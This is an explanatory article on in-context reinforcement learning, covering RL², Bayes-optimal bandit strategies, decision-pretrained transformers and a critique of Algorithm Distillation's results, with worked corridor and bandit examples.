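# In-context reinforcement learning: adapting to new tasks without weight updates or explicit search

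## What does it mean for a network with fixed weights to learn from trial and error?

A trained neural network does in-context reinforcement learning when it improves at a task through trial, error and reward while its weights stay fixed. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and most machine learning works by changing them. Here, the network instead receives a record of its past actions and the rewards that followed, along with its view of the present situation. As this record, called the context, grows, the same weights produce better actions. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained one of the first such networks and had it navigate mazes. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces the name to later work on Algorithm Distillation, a method that trains a network on the recorded learning histories of other programs.

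### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. For example, an agent, here a program that chooses movements, might start at one end of a straight corridor with the goal ten steps away at the other end. A side passage also leads from the start to the goal but takes sixteen steps, and a few dead ends branch off.

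The *state* is the situation at a given moment, in this case the agent's position. An *action* is one choice, such as a step forward. A *reward* is a number that follows each action. Duan and colleagues gave their maze agent 1 for reaching the target and took away 0.04 for every step (plus a tiny penalty for hitting walls), and the same numbers will do for the corridor. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over one run. The straight walk therefore earns 1 − 10 × 0.04 = 0.6, and the side passage earns 1 − 16 × 0.04 = 0.36. A *policy* is the rule that maps what the agent has seen to a probability for each action. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, write the aim of ordinary reinforcement learning as finding the policy π with the highest expected return,

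$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the last step, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In the corridor γ is 1, so all rewards count equally.

An *episode* is one run at a task from start to end. In the corridor, it ends when the agent reaches the goal or has taken thirty steps. A *lifetime* is the series of episodes on one task during which the agent keeps its context. Between episodes the agent goes back to the start, but the layout stays the same and the agent keeps its record.

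Papers use "trial" and "episode" in opposite senses, which can make a result look ten times better or worse than it is. Duan and colleagues call the whole series of runs a "trial". In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, which presents the agent AdA, the Adaptive Agents Team at DeepMind (2023) calls a single run a "trial" and the whole series an "episode". A footnote says the team reversed the earlier convention to match research on human behaviour. From here on, "episode" or "attempt" means one run and "lifetime" means the whole series, whichever words a paper uses.

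### Learning in the weights and learning in the context

In-weights learning is the usual kind. The agent plays some episodes, and a training procedure then works out how a small change to each weight would affect the return and adjusts the weights to raise it. This method, gradient descent, is slow. Duan and colleagues noted that the leading programs for Atari games needed tens of thousands of episodes per game, or nearly forty days of continuous play, while the human player in the same comparison had two hours of play.

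Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, set the two kinds of learning side by side. Slightly simplified:

$$\text{in weights: } \pi_{\theta'}(a \mid o), \quad \theta' = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta; \tau)$$

$$\text{in context: } \pi_{\theta}(a \mid o, C), \quad \theta \text{ unchanged}$$

Here $a$ is the action, $o$ the current observation, θ the weights, τ the experience collected so far, $\mathcal{L}$ a measure of how badly the agent did, and α the step size. In the upper line, experience changes θ, so the agent would keep the benefit even if the experience were then deleted. In the lower line, experience is an extra input, the context $C$, and deleting it returns the agent to where it began.

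An agent that learns in context still relies heavily on its weights, which hold everything common to the tasks it trained on. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) illustrates this with a racing game in which the slipperiness of the track varies. The driver already knows how to steer and when to brake, but has to find out on the spot how slippery today's track is. In the corridor example, the weights might hold the knowledge that solid things stay solid and that buildings tend to have more than one way through, while the context holds the fact that this particular passage is closed.

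An agent can learn through its context and its weights at once. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026), Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues ran a language model with nine billion weights through streams of related tasks, such as repairing one code repository, and scored it on each task before it could learn from that task. The model solved 28.8% of tasks with no adaptation, 37.0% with the better of two methods for updating its weights, 49.4% with frozen weights and past attempts kept in context, and 51.6% with both kinds of adaptation. Unlike in the corridor example, these gains carried over from earlier tasks to later ones and did not come from repeated attempts at a single task. The trade-off between context and weights is still general. Experience in the context is available on the very next attempt but competes for limited room. Storing it in the weights avoids that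 limit, but updating them takes a lot of computation, and an update that helps with one task can hurt another.

A network with fixed weights can learn under the standard definition that Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) adopt in *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition*, under which a program learns if its performance at a task improves with experience. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) treats any reinforcement learning algorithm as a mapping from histories to action probabilities, and a network with fixed weights computes such a mapping when the history is in its context. A network that ignores its history also fits this description, but it doesn't learn because its performance doesn't improve with experience. Run and Ding therefore ask that an agent given the same observation with two different contexts shift its choice in the direction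 the evidence supports and do better as a result.

### How a transformer reads its context

The early networks were recurrent and compressed the record so far into a fixed-size set of internal values, which they updated at each step. Most current ones are transformers, which keep the entries of the record separate and use an operation called attention to draw on them.

*Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, describes attention with three kinds of vector (lists of numbers). The network turns its current input into a *query* and each entry in the context into a *key* and a *value*. It measures how well the query matches each key, converts the match scores into weights that add up to 1, and returns the average of the values under those weights:

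$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ stack up the queries, keys and values, $d_k$ is the length of a key, and softmax does the conversion into weights. If three entries have scaled scores of 2, 0 and 0, softmax gives them weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, so the best match supplies most of the answer. (These attention weights are recomputed at every step, unlike the network's own weights, which in this setting never change.)

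When the agent starts its second attempt at the corridor, a query formed from "I am at the start" could match the entries from the same place in the first attempt. Their values could carry the information that going forward led to a wall and no reward, and later layers could then lower the probability of going forward. Attention makes this possible, but experiments are needed to show whether trained networks do anything this simple.

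### Three agents in a blocked corridor

Now suppose an obstacle blocks the corridor three steps from the start, and an agent cannot detect it until it gets there. All the agents learned the corridor in training, but they respond differently to the obstacle.

A *fixed skill* is a response learned in training that does not improve with experience of the current task. An agent that can only walk straight ahead keeps pushing when it meets a block. If it also learned a detour in training, it turns round at the block and takes the side passage every time, which is still a fixed skill. A *planner* compares routes on an internal map before it moves. An *adapting agent* tries a route, fails, and does better on the next attempt because the failure is in its context.

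| Agent | Attempt one | Attempt two | Attempt five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed skill, no detour | Pushes at the block until time runs out; return −1.2 | The same | The same |
| Fixed skill with a detour | Walks to the block, turns back, takes the side passage; 22 steps, return 0.12 | The same | The same |
| Planner whose map includes the block | Takes the side passage at once; 16 steps, return 0.36 | The same | The same |
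| Adapting agent | Meets the block, tries dead ends, runs out of time; return −1.2 | Finds the side passage after a wrong turn; 20 steps, return 0.20 | Takes the side passage at once; 16 steps, return 0.36 |

In the table, only the adapting agent improves, but the planner has the large advantage of an up-to-date map. With an old map, it walks to the block, corrects the map, works out a new route and arrives after 22 steps, the same as the agent with a trained detour. On its second attempt it needs 16. An observer therefore can't distinguish the planner from the fixed skill by watching only the first attempt. Over five attempts, the observer would see the planner improve with experience.

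Planning with an outdated model is a problem with a long history. IntroRL's *Chapter 8 Planning & Learning*, which reproduces figures from the standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, includes their "blocking maze", where the shortest route closes partway through and a longer one opens. According to the caption in CMPUT 397's *Worksheet 9* (2019), the change comes after 1,000 steps. The agents use Sutton's Dyna design, which learns a model of the world as it goes and plans with it. A version with an exploration bonus did better both before and after the change.

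The adapting agent also has a real counterpart. Duan and colleagues put their network in small, unfamiliar mazes with the target's location unknown, and let it try each maze several times. Its successful runs took 52.4 steps on average in the first episode and 39.1 in the second. In 91.7% of the mazes, the second route was at most as long as the first. The gains stopped after that, with averages of 42.6, 43.5 and 43.9 steps in episodes three to five. The network had trained on lifetimes of only two episodes, and it sometimes forgot where the target was and searched again. It therefore only partly reached the ideal in the last row of the table.

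These mazes were also unfamiliar from the start, whereas the corridor is a known route that has closed. This matters if the agent's knowledge of the corridor is in its context, because after twenty successful straight walks and one failure, most of the evidence there still favors walking straight. Run and Ding treat this as the central difficulty of changing environments, where an agent has to judge which parts of its record still apply.

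### One's own attempts and other people's examples

In-context learning is a broader term than in-context reinforcement learning. For example, a language model shown "hello → bonjour" and "thank you → merci" will translate "goodbye" into French without any change to its weights. In *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) regard this kind of learning from a few examples as one narrow part of a range that also includes following instructions, active exploration and reinforcement learning.

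Worked examples contain the answers, whereas a reward only measures how well an action turned out. An agent learning from rewards has to find better actions for itself, so its own choices determine what evidence it gets. If an agent receives a recording of someone else taking the side passage, it can copy the recording and score 0.36 on its first attempt, without trial and error. If the context instead contains a recording of its own failure, an agent that merely copies will walk into the block again.

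Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, found that language models behave more like copiers than the usual description of them suggests. They gave models their own earlier attempts at programming problems together with the scores, then inverted the scores, randomised them or left them out. Performance improved over repeated attempts in much the same way in every condition. A stricter comparison used the same stored attempts under every condition, across 360 pairings of a model with a problem. The stored attempts brought no improvement in 213 pairings, false scores worked at least as well as true ones in 133, and true scores made the difference in only 14. Showing one model its worst attempt raised the rate at which it reproduced that attempt from 0.7% to 3.1%, and adding the true, low score reduced the rate only to 2.5%. The six models were small or mid-range,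 so the result may not hold for the strongest ones, but it shows that a rising score over attempts is weak evidence of learning from reward.

### A separate kind, or one of the others?

When an agent reaches its goal although the usual route is closed, it may have used a response fixed during training, compared routes before moving, or adapted to the results of its own attempts. The third explanation may turn out to be another way of describing one of the first two.

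Whether a network with fixed weights learns from trial and error or only exercises a fixed skill depends largely on how well its behavior generalizes. If it has learned to go around a blocked corridor, for example, the question is whether it can also handle kinds of blockage it never met in training. One can argue that the skill is fixed because the weights do not change, so the complete rule for turning records of past attempts into actions exists before the agent's lifetime begins. Beck and colleagues formalize this view by treating a whole lifetime as one long episode in which the identity of the task is hidden from the agent. The adapting agent then follows a single unchanging policy, and "if the corridor was blocked last time, take the side passage" is a reflex that responds to a longer history. But the code of a gradient descent program does not change while it runs either, and nobody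 calls its results a fixed skill.

One can also argue that in-context reinforcement learning is planning. The agent tries routes, notes the outcomes and settles on the best, as a planner does, but it tries them in the corridor instead of on a map. Or the network might build a map from its context and compare routes on it each time it acts, in which case the attempts only fill in the map. We can't tell from behaviour alone whether the agent is planning, as the example of the planner with the old map shows.

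If an agent's weights stay fixed but its success at a blocked task rises over its lifetime because of the actions and rewards in its context, can responses settled in training or a comparison of predicted outcomes fully explain the improvement, or is something else needed? The answer matters because people often infer that a system has a goal when it reaches the same end by different means. If trial and error in context can produce that variety by itself, anyone making this inference needs to specify which process produced the behavior.

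## Why does training across many tasks produce a network that learns?

A network with fixed weights can use its record of past attempts only if training has already given it a rule for doing so. Training on a single task doesn't, because the network can score well by storing the solution. If the task changes every few episodes and the input doesn't identify the new one, a stored solution fails, and the network has to work from what has happened so far. Duan and colleagues built RL² on this idea. The name refers to how a slow reinforcement learning algorithm, which adjusts the weights, produces a fast one that runs in the network's memory.

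Each round of training has four steps:

1. The training program draws a task at random from a large family, such as a maze with a new layout and a new target.
2. It clears the network's memory.
3. The network plays several episodes of the task. At every step it receives the current observation, its last action, the reward that followed and a flag that marks the end of an episode. Its memory carries over from each episode to the next.
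4. The slow algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the total reward over all these episodes.

After many rounds of training, the researchers freeze the weights and test the network on new tasks. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues described nearly the same method in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, also from 2016. Their network did no better than chance, even on the easiest tasks, when they withheld the reward from its input.

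### Reward over a whole lifetime

The fourth step sets the objective:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim p(M)}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^t r_t\right], \qquad a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid o_t, C_t)$$

Here $M$ is a task, $p(M)$ is the distribution of tasks, $H$ is the last step of the whole lifetime, and $C_t$ is the context at step $t$. Unlike the ordinary objective, this one sums past the end of the first episode and averages over many tasks.

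In the blocked corridor, an agent that walks to the block and turns back on every attempt earns 0.12 each time, or 0.60 over five episodes. An agent that turns back only on the first attempt, then heads straight for the side passage, earns 0.12 + 4 × 0.36 = 1.56. The two earn the same on the first attempt, so training can favor the agent that remembers the block only if it optimizes reward over a lifetime rather than a single episode.

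The same objective can make it worthwhile to give up reward early on. Wang and colleagues showed this with a *bandit*, a task in which the agent repeatedly picks one of several arms, like the levers of slot machines, each with its own reward rate. A pull is an episode of one step, and a lifetime is a series of pulls. Their bandit had eleven arms. Nine always gave a reward of 1, and one always gave 5, but its position changed from task to task. The eleventh gave between 0.1 and 1, and the amount indicated the position of the best arm (0.2 meant arm two, for example).

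With only one pull, the informative arm is a poor choice, because it pays 0.55 on average and a random pick among the other ten pays 1.4. But each lifetime lasted five pulls. Pulling the informative arm once and then the best arm four times earns 20.55 on average, while trying the other arms one by one earns 11. Even with two pulls, starting with the informative arm is better, at 5.55 against 3.2. The trained network pulled it once and then went to the best arm every time.

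### A fixed table that looks like learning from failure

Wang and colleagues also used a family of tasks small enough to solve by hand. Each task has two arms, A and B. One arm, chosen at random for each task, gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, and the other gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.1.

Suppose the agent pulls A and gets nothing. A good arm loses one time in ten and a bad arm nine times in ten, so by Bayes' rule the chance that A is the good arm falls from 0.5 to 0.1:

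$$P(\text{A good} \mid \text{A lost}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.9} = 0.1$$

B is now the good arm with probability 0.9, and its expected pay is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A's is 0.18. Every later pull shifts the odds by a factor of nine. A win on A or a loss on B multiplies the odds that A is good by nine, and a loss on A or a win on B divides them by nine. The best next action for any history follows from this:

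| History | Chance that A is good | Next pull | Expected pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.5 | Either | 0.50 |
| A lost | 0.1 | B | 0.82 |
| A won | 0.9 | A | 0.82 |
| A lost, B won | 0.012 | B | 0.89 |
| A lost, B lost | 0.5 | Either | 0.50 |
| A lost, B won, B lost | 0.1 | B | 0.82 |

This policy is Bayes-optimal for these tasks, meaning that it earns the most reward on average for an agent that starts with the true distribution of tasks and updates correctly on evidence. Both arms give equally strong evidence, so the agent never has to give up reward to explore, whereas it did with eleven arms.

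Averaged over many tasks, an agent that follows the table earns a reward of 0.50 on its first pull, 0.82 on its second and third, and 0.88 on its fourth. It drops an arm that failed and, in the last row, stays with an arm that succeeded once and later failed. To an observer this looks like learning from failure, but the table never changes during a lifetime and the agent only moves from row to row.

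### How training fills in the table

*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains why training can arrive at such a table although nobody gives the network Bayes' rule. In 1,000 training tasks where the network happens to pull A first, A is the good arm in about 500. The pull loses in about 50 of those and in about 450 of the others. The history "A lost" therefore occurs in about 500 tasks, and A is the good arm in about 50 of them, a fraction of 0.1, the same as Bayes' rule gives.

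In these 500 tasks, pulling B next wins about 410 times, and pulling A again wins about 90 times. The slow algorithm raises the probability of B because B brought more reward. The network's input never reveals which arm is good, so the most it can do is choose the action that works best on average across the tasks that share its history. Random sampling has already mixed those tasks in the proportions that Bayes' rule prescribes. In general, the probability of a reward $r$ for an action $a$ after a history $h$ is

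$$P(r \mid h, a) = \sum_{M} P(M \mid h)\, P(r \mid M, a)$$

where $P(M \mid h)$ is the *posterior*, the probability of each task given the history. Ortega and colleagues describe the result as *amortized* inference: training does the work in advance, so acting takes only a cheap pass through the network.

A network could not store the table row by row, because the two-armed task has 4²⁰ possible histories after 20 pulls, about a trillion. But the agent only needs the balance of evidence between the two arms, which takes at most 41 values over those pulls. This balance is a *sufficient statistic*, a summary that keeps everything in the past that matters for the next choice. Ortega and colleagues argue that the trained memory works as a *state machine* over these summaries, meaning that a fixed rule moves the memory from one state to another with each new input.

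Ortega and colleagues illustrated this with a small recurrent network that predicted the tosses of a coin of unknown bias. An optimal predictor needs only the numbers of heads and tails so far, and after $n$ tosses with $n_H$ heads it gives heads a probability of $(n_H+1)/(n+2)$. Heads-then-tails and tails-then-heads lead to the same state, so the states form a grid. When they plotted the trained network's memory states, these formed much the same grid.

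### Comparing trained networks with optimal ones

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested the theory on 14 families of tasks for which they could work out the Bayes-optimal solution. In ten families, the network predicted the next item in a random sequence, such as a series of coin tosses. The other four were two-armed bandits. They trained ten recurrent networks on each family, with lifetimes of 20 steps.

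They first compared the trained networks' behavior with that of the optimal agents. For the prediction tasks, they measured the gap between the network's probabilities and the optimal ones. For the bandits, they compared the reward collected, since several policies can be equally good (as in the rows marked "either" above). On these measures, the trained networks were almost indistinguishable from the optimal agents, and training runs that started from different random weights converged on the same behavior.

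Two systems can behave alike but compute differently, so Mikulik and colleagues also checked whether one could simulate the other. They gave both systems the same inputs and trained a small network to translate the memory state of one into a memory state of the other. The second system then produced an output from the translated state. If this output matches the first system's, the second simulates the first.

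The Bayes-optimal agent simulated the trained networks well, but the networks did not always simulate it accurately. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the networks keep more detail than they need. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads put the optimal predictor in the same state but may put a trained network in two different states. One state of the optimal predictor can then correspond to several network states, so no single translation between them is right.

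This is good evidence for the theory, though only on small problems, where two to four numbers can summarize the past. The match between memory states is weaker evidence than the match between outputs, because on the bandits the memory of an *untrained* network also translated well. This is probably because a random recurrent network tends to give each input sequence its own state, from which the extra network can recover the counts.

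RL² may also fall short of the optimum on tasks this small. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) repeated the simulation test on RL² and on a version with extra modules that learn to predict upcoming inputs. On a two-armed bandit, the version with these modules came closer to the Bayes-optimal states.

### Training on the right action

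Duan and colleagues had already found a limit of training on reward when they compared RL² with the Gittins index, which is Bayes-optimal for bandits that go on indefinitely with later rewards counting for less. With 5 arms and 10 pulls, RL² collected an average reward of 6.7 and the Gittins index 6.6. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, RL² collected 438.9, the Gittins index 463.7, and random pulls 249.6. When they trained the same kind of network to copy the Gittins index's choices, it caught up. The network could therefore carry out the better strategy, but training on reward had not produced it.

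Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, made supervised training the whole method. To build one training example for their *decision-pretrained transformer*, they draw a task, a record of interactions with it, which can be as poor as random behavior, and a state $s$ from the same task. They label the example with the action $a^\star$ that is optimal in that state, and train the transformer to predict the label from the state and the record $C$:

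$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(a^\star \mid s, C)\right]$$

In Algorithm Distillation, by contrast, the label is whatever action the recorded program took next, good or bad.

In a new task, the transformer starts with an empty context. It samples an action from its output probabilities, adds the result to the context and repeats. In the two-armed example, half of the labels for an empty context are A and half are B, so it picks each arm with probability 0.5. After "A lost", 450 of every 500 labels are B, so it picks B with probability 0.9.

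This amounts to *posterior sampling*, which for bandits is known as Thompson sampling and dates to 1933. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) divides it into three steps, which the transformer performs implicitly in one pass: it forms a posterior over tasks, samples a task from it, and follows the best policy for that task. As the record grows, the posterior narrows and the choices become less random.

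Lee and colleagues found that decision pretraining produced useful exploration, although they had trained only on correct answers. On five-armed bandits, the transformer matched Thompson sampling and another standard exploration method over 500 pulls. They also tested it in a 10 × 10 room with an invisible goal that gives a reward only while the agent stands on it. For 20 goal positions left out of training, they gave the transformer a record of random wandering that had earned 1.1 on average, and it earned 61.5. With no record to start from, it solved the tasks faster than Algorithm Distillation and ended with a higher return than RL². Later maze experiments on the network's internal workings also use decision pretraining.

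Training with this method requires the optimal actions, which are often unknown. Lee and colleagues got nearly the same results using actions from agents that had each learned a single training task by ordinary reinforcement learning.

Posterior sampling is not Bayes-optimal, however. After "A lost", the Bayes-optimal agent always pulls B and expects 0.82, whereas a posterior sampler still pulls A one time in ten and expects 0.756. The loss is much larger in the eleven-armed bandit. The informative arm is never the best arm, so it would never appear as a label, and a transformer that reproduced its labels would never pull it. Wang and colleagues saw the same limitation in Thompson sampling, which searched for the best arm among the other ten even when they supplied the true distribution of tasks. Unlike a label that names the best action, a lifetime objective rewards an action for the information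 it brings. Labels are easier to train on, though, and Ortega and colleagues consider a Bayes-optimal policy far more challenging to learn than Thompson sampling.

### What the theory guarantees

Lee and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the transformer's actions follow the same distribution as those of posterior sampling. Two of these assumptions are that the network fits the training distribution perfectly and that the person or algorithm that produced the training records chose actions based only on what it had observed. If an expert who already knew the answer had filled the records with pulls of B, the number of pulls would itself reveal the good arm, and the network could learn to choose the most frequently pulled arm instead of using the rewards. For tasks with several steps, the proof also requires the network to see which actions it has already taken in the current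 episode, so that it keeps acting on a single sampled task, but the experiments left this information out.

The proof leads to a bound on *regret*, the total reward that the agent loses compared with the best policy for each task. For tasks with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $T$ steps per episode, the expected regret over $K$ episodes is at most of the order of

$$\rho\, T^{3/2} S \sqrt{AK}$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. Total regret grows with the square root of $K$, so the bound on the average loss per episode halves when the number of episodes quadruples. The factor $\rho$ caps how much more common any task can be at test time than it was in training. If the two distributions are the same, $\rho$ is 1. If a task is ten times as common in testing, $\rho$ is 10 and the guarantee is ten times weaker. If a task never occurred in training, $\rho$ is infinite and nothing is guaranteed.

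Even inside the training distribution, the guarantee holds only on average. If an agent's first pull in the two-armed task is on the good arm, that pull loses one time in ten, and an agent following the table then switches to the bad arm. Switching is the right choice given the evidence, even though it is wrong for that task.

The argument from Ortega and colleagues requires that the network be large enough to represent the optimal strategy and that training reach the minimum of its loss. For lifetimes longer than those in training, the result depends on how well the network generalizes. Binz and colleagues know of no theorem that guarantees that training finds the optimum, although in practice it often comes close. In *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025) proved for a simplified setting that one of the best possible sets of weights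 makes a transformer learn in context, but their proof leaves open whether training will find those weights.

Training across many tasks doesn't always produce a network that learns. In another experiment by Wang and colleagues, the network saw two unfamiliar pictures, one of which brought a reward throughout the lifetime, so it needed to see only one outcome to choose correctly from then on. Some networks learned to do this with pictures they had never seen in training, but even with the best settings, only 43% of training runs reached perfect performance.

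Outside the training distribution, an agent can fail in ways that more experience doesn't fix. Suppose an agent with the two-armed table faces a task in which A gives a reward with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.3. Both arms fail more often than they succeed, so each one soon looks like the bad arm, and the agent keeps switching between them however many pulls it gets. An ordinary method that tracked each arm separately would settle on A, but this agent remembers only the balance of evidence between the arms, which was all that mattered in training. Wang and colleagues observed a failure of this kind in networks trained on linked arms, where one arm succeeds exactly as often as the other fails. These networks did worse than they otherwise would have on arms with unrelated rates.

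Other changes do little or no harm. Networks trained on arms with reward probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, or 0.75 and 0.25, did about as well on arms with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 as networks trained on those. This is because the best action in every row of the table stays the same, although each pull is weaker evidence at 0.6 and 0.4. Performance on a new task depends on whether it calls for the same responses to the same histories, which a network's designers may not be able to tell in advance.

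The same dependence holds for decision pretraining. According to *In-Context Curiosity* (2025), transformers trained on biased data can pick up accidental correlations, so that they do well on familiar tasks and fail on unfamiliar ones, even in simple bandits. In their survey, Moeini and colleagues similarly describe RL²-type networks as matching a new task to similar training tasks and acting as if they were in one of them. One remedy is to widen the training distribution. *Vintix II* (Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues, 2026) extends decision pretraining to hundreds of varied tasks and reports clear gains on held-out tasks.

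## Did Algorithm Distillation produce a learning algorithm or one simple rule?

Algorithm Distillation trains a transformer on recordings of other programs as they learn. It needs no live practice during training, unlike RL², and no correct answers, unlike decision pretraining. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) found in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* that the transformer kept improving at new tasks with its weights frozen, and did so faster than the programs it had learned from. They concluded that it had learned a reinforcement learning algorithm. But their tasks were so similar that one simple rule might explain most of the results.

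### Training on records of learning

The method has three steps:

1. Researchers choose many tasks, such as the same room with the goal in different places. For each one, they train an ordinary reinforcement learning program from scratch and save its *learning history*: every observation, action and reward, from the first clumsy episodes to the last skilled ones.
2. They cut stretches of several episodes from these histories and train a single transformer to predict each action from everything before it in the stretch.
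3. They freeze the weights and test the transformer on new tasks in the same way as the decision-pretrained one, starting from an empty context. When the context is full, the oldest entries drop out.

The loss in the second step has the same form as in decision pretraining, with the original learner's action in place of the best one:

$$\min_\theta \; \sum_{n,\,t} -\log \pi_\theta(a_{n,t} \mid o_{n,t}, C_{n,t})$$

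Here $a_{n,t}$ is the action the learner took at step $t$ of task $n$, $o_{n,t}$ is what it observed, and $C_{n,t}$ is its history up to then. A step adds 0.69 to the loss if the transformer gives the learner's action a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 if it gives a probability of 0.9. The transformer receives rewards as part of the history, but the loss does not favor high rewards over low ones.

The transformer can still improve because the learning histories it was trained on show improvement. Suppose a learner reaches the goal in 20% of its episodes and, a little later, in 25%. With the earlier episodes in its context, the transformer best predicts the next actions by acting like a learner that succeeds 25% of the time. To do that, it must head for the goal slightly more often, and only the rewards in the context indicate where the goal is. In a new task, the transformer's own episodes fill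 the context. If 20% of them succeed, it continues at 25%, those better episodes enter the context, and the next ones are better still. Laskin and colleagues call what it learns a *policy improvement operator*, a mapping from the record of one policy to a better policy.

A comparison network, called expert distillation, learned from the same kind of contexts, but these contained only recordings of fully trained experts. The expert heads for the goal in every recorded episode, so the best prediction is that it will repeat its earlier behavior. In a new task, the network has no earlier episodes to continue and has not been trained to search. After its first failure, its context contains an unsuccessful episode, which never occurred in its training data.

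### What the transformers achieved

Laskin and colleagues chose tasks that an agent cannot identify by looking, so that it has to explore:

| Environment | What differs between tasks | Set-up | Algorithm Distillation's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-armed bandit | Which arms tend to pay | 100 pulls | Close to the algorithm it imitated |
| Dark Room | The goal's position on a 9 × 9 grid | 20 steps from the center; reward of 1 for each step on the goal | Matched RL² |
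| Dark Room (Hard) | The goal's position on a 17 × 17 grid | Reward of 1, once only | Matched RL² |
| Dark Key-to-Door | The positions of an invisible key and door, 81 × 81 = 6,561 combinations | 50 steps from a random start; reward of 1 for the key and 1 for the door | Matched RL² on mostly unseen combinations |
| Watermaze | The position of a hidden platform | 50 steps from the center, with camera images of 72 × 96 pixels | Within 13% of RL² |

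In the two Dark Rooms and Key-to-Door, the agent perceives only its own coordinates. Fewer than 2,000 of Key-to-Door's 6,561 combinations of key and door positions occurred in training. Laskin and colleagues used the final score of RL², which trained for a billion steps by interacting with the environment, as an approximate upper bound.

Expert distillation stayed flat or got worse in both Dark Rooms and in Watermaze. It improved slightly in Key-to-Door, where the random start sometimes put the agent next to the key.

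In the bandit, the recordings came from the upper confidence bound algorithm (UCB), which scores each arm by its average reward plus a bonus that shrinks as the arm gets more pulls. The reward lay under odd-numbered arms 95% of the time in training and under even-numbered arms 95% of the time at test. Algorithm Distillation still did nearly as well as UCB, while RL² and expert distillation did not generalize to the test. UCB treats all arms alike, so a network that copies it is under less pressure to favor odd arms than one trained on reward, which earns more in training by favoring them. However, even arms had held the reward 5% of the time in training, so the test made a rare situation 19 times as common rather than introducing a new one.

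Laskin and colleagues ran further experiments on how the improvement comes about. In one, they varied the length of the context. Improvement began to appear when the context held about one episode, and near-optimal learning required two to four. In another, they filled the context in advance with episodes from a learner at different stages, from nearly random to nearly expert. Expert distillation roughly maintained its starting performance. Algorithm Distillation improved every starting policy until it was near-optimal, and got there sooner when the starting policy was better.

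The third concerned speed. The transformer learned in fewer steps than the programs it imitated, although those programs ended up performing slightly better. Laskin and colleagues attribute the faster learning to how they recorded the data. In the Dark environments, 100 copies of the learner practiced in parallel and shared what they learned, so each copy's log shows improvement that came from the experience of all 100. They got a similar gain from a learner that practiced alone when they recorded 2,000 episodes per task and kept every tenth. The transformer then trained on 200-episode histories in which the learner improved ten times as much from one episode to the next.

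### Return to where the reward was

Soon after the paper appeared, the AI researcher Sam Marks objected that the experiments did not show a general learning algorithm, because the tasks were too similar and too simple. Dark Room is a single environment with 81 possible goals, and the goal stays in one place for the whole lifetime, so once the context contains a reward, it also contains the goal's position. An agent therefore needs only one rule: if the context contains a reward, return to where it appeared, and otherwise wander. Marks suspected that the transformer had learned roughly this rule, plus a tendency to act more clumsily when its context looked like a beginner's.

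An agent with this rule still does in-context reinforcement learning, since rewards in its context make it better at the task. The dispute is about how wide a range of tasks it can adapt to. In the blocked corridor, the rule would send the agent back to the remembered goal but doesn't specify which route is open. Dark Room has no walls, so a network trained there never has to learn that a route can stop working while the goal still gives reward.

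The rule fits both Dark Rooms completely, but it leaves open how the agent searches before its first reward. In the 9 × 9 room, four well-planned walks of 20 steps can cover all 80 cells around the starting point, and Tarasov, Nikulin and colleagues (2025) note in *Yes, Q-learning Helps Offline In-Context RL* that an ideal agent needs at most four episodes. An agent that wanders aimlessly would usually take longer. Laskin and colleagues did not compare their transformer with a hand-written version of the rule, which would have shown whether the transformer searched better than aimless wandering.

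The failure of expert distillation is also consistent with this. Every episode in the expert recordings succeeds, so the network can't learn to respond differently to success and failure. Marks guessed that it picks a goal familiar from training and keeps walking there, whether or not it gets a reward.

The need for two to four episodes of context looks at first like a sign of something more elaborate. But suppose an agent in Key-to-Door found the key at step 10 of the last episode and now needs 15 steps to get back. With a context of 50 steps, the record of that reward drops out at step 11, before the agent arrives. A context of two episodes always contains the whole of the last one, so the rule itself needs about that much. (Laskin and colleagues name Dark Room as the environment in their text and Key-to-Door in the figure's caption. In Dark Room, where the agent can stand on the goal until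 the episode ends, the rule needs less.)

One of Marks's readers pointed out that the agent in Watermaze has to find its way by sight. This is harder than reading off coordinates because the network must recognize places from images, but the logic of the task is the same. Each episode starts at the center, so an agent that also starts out facing the same way could even repeat the moves that worked last time.

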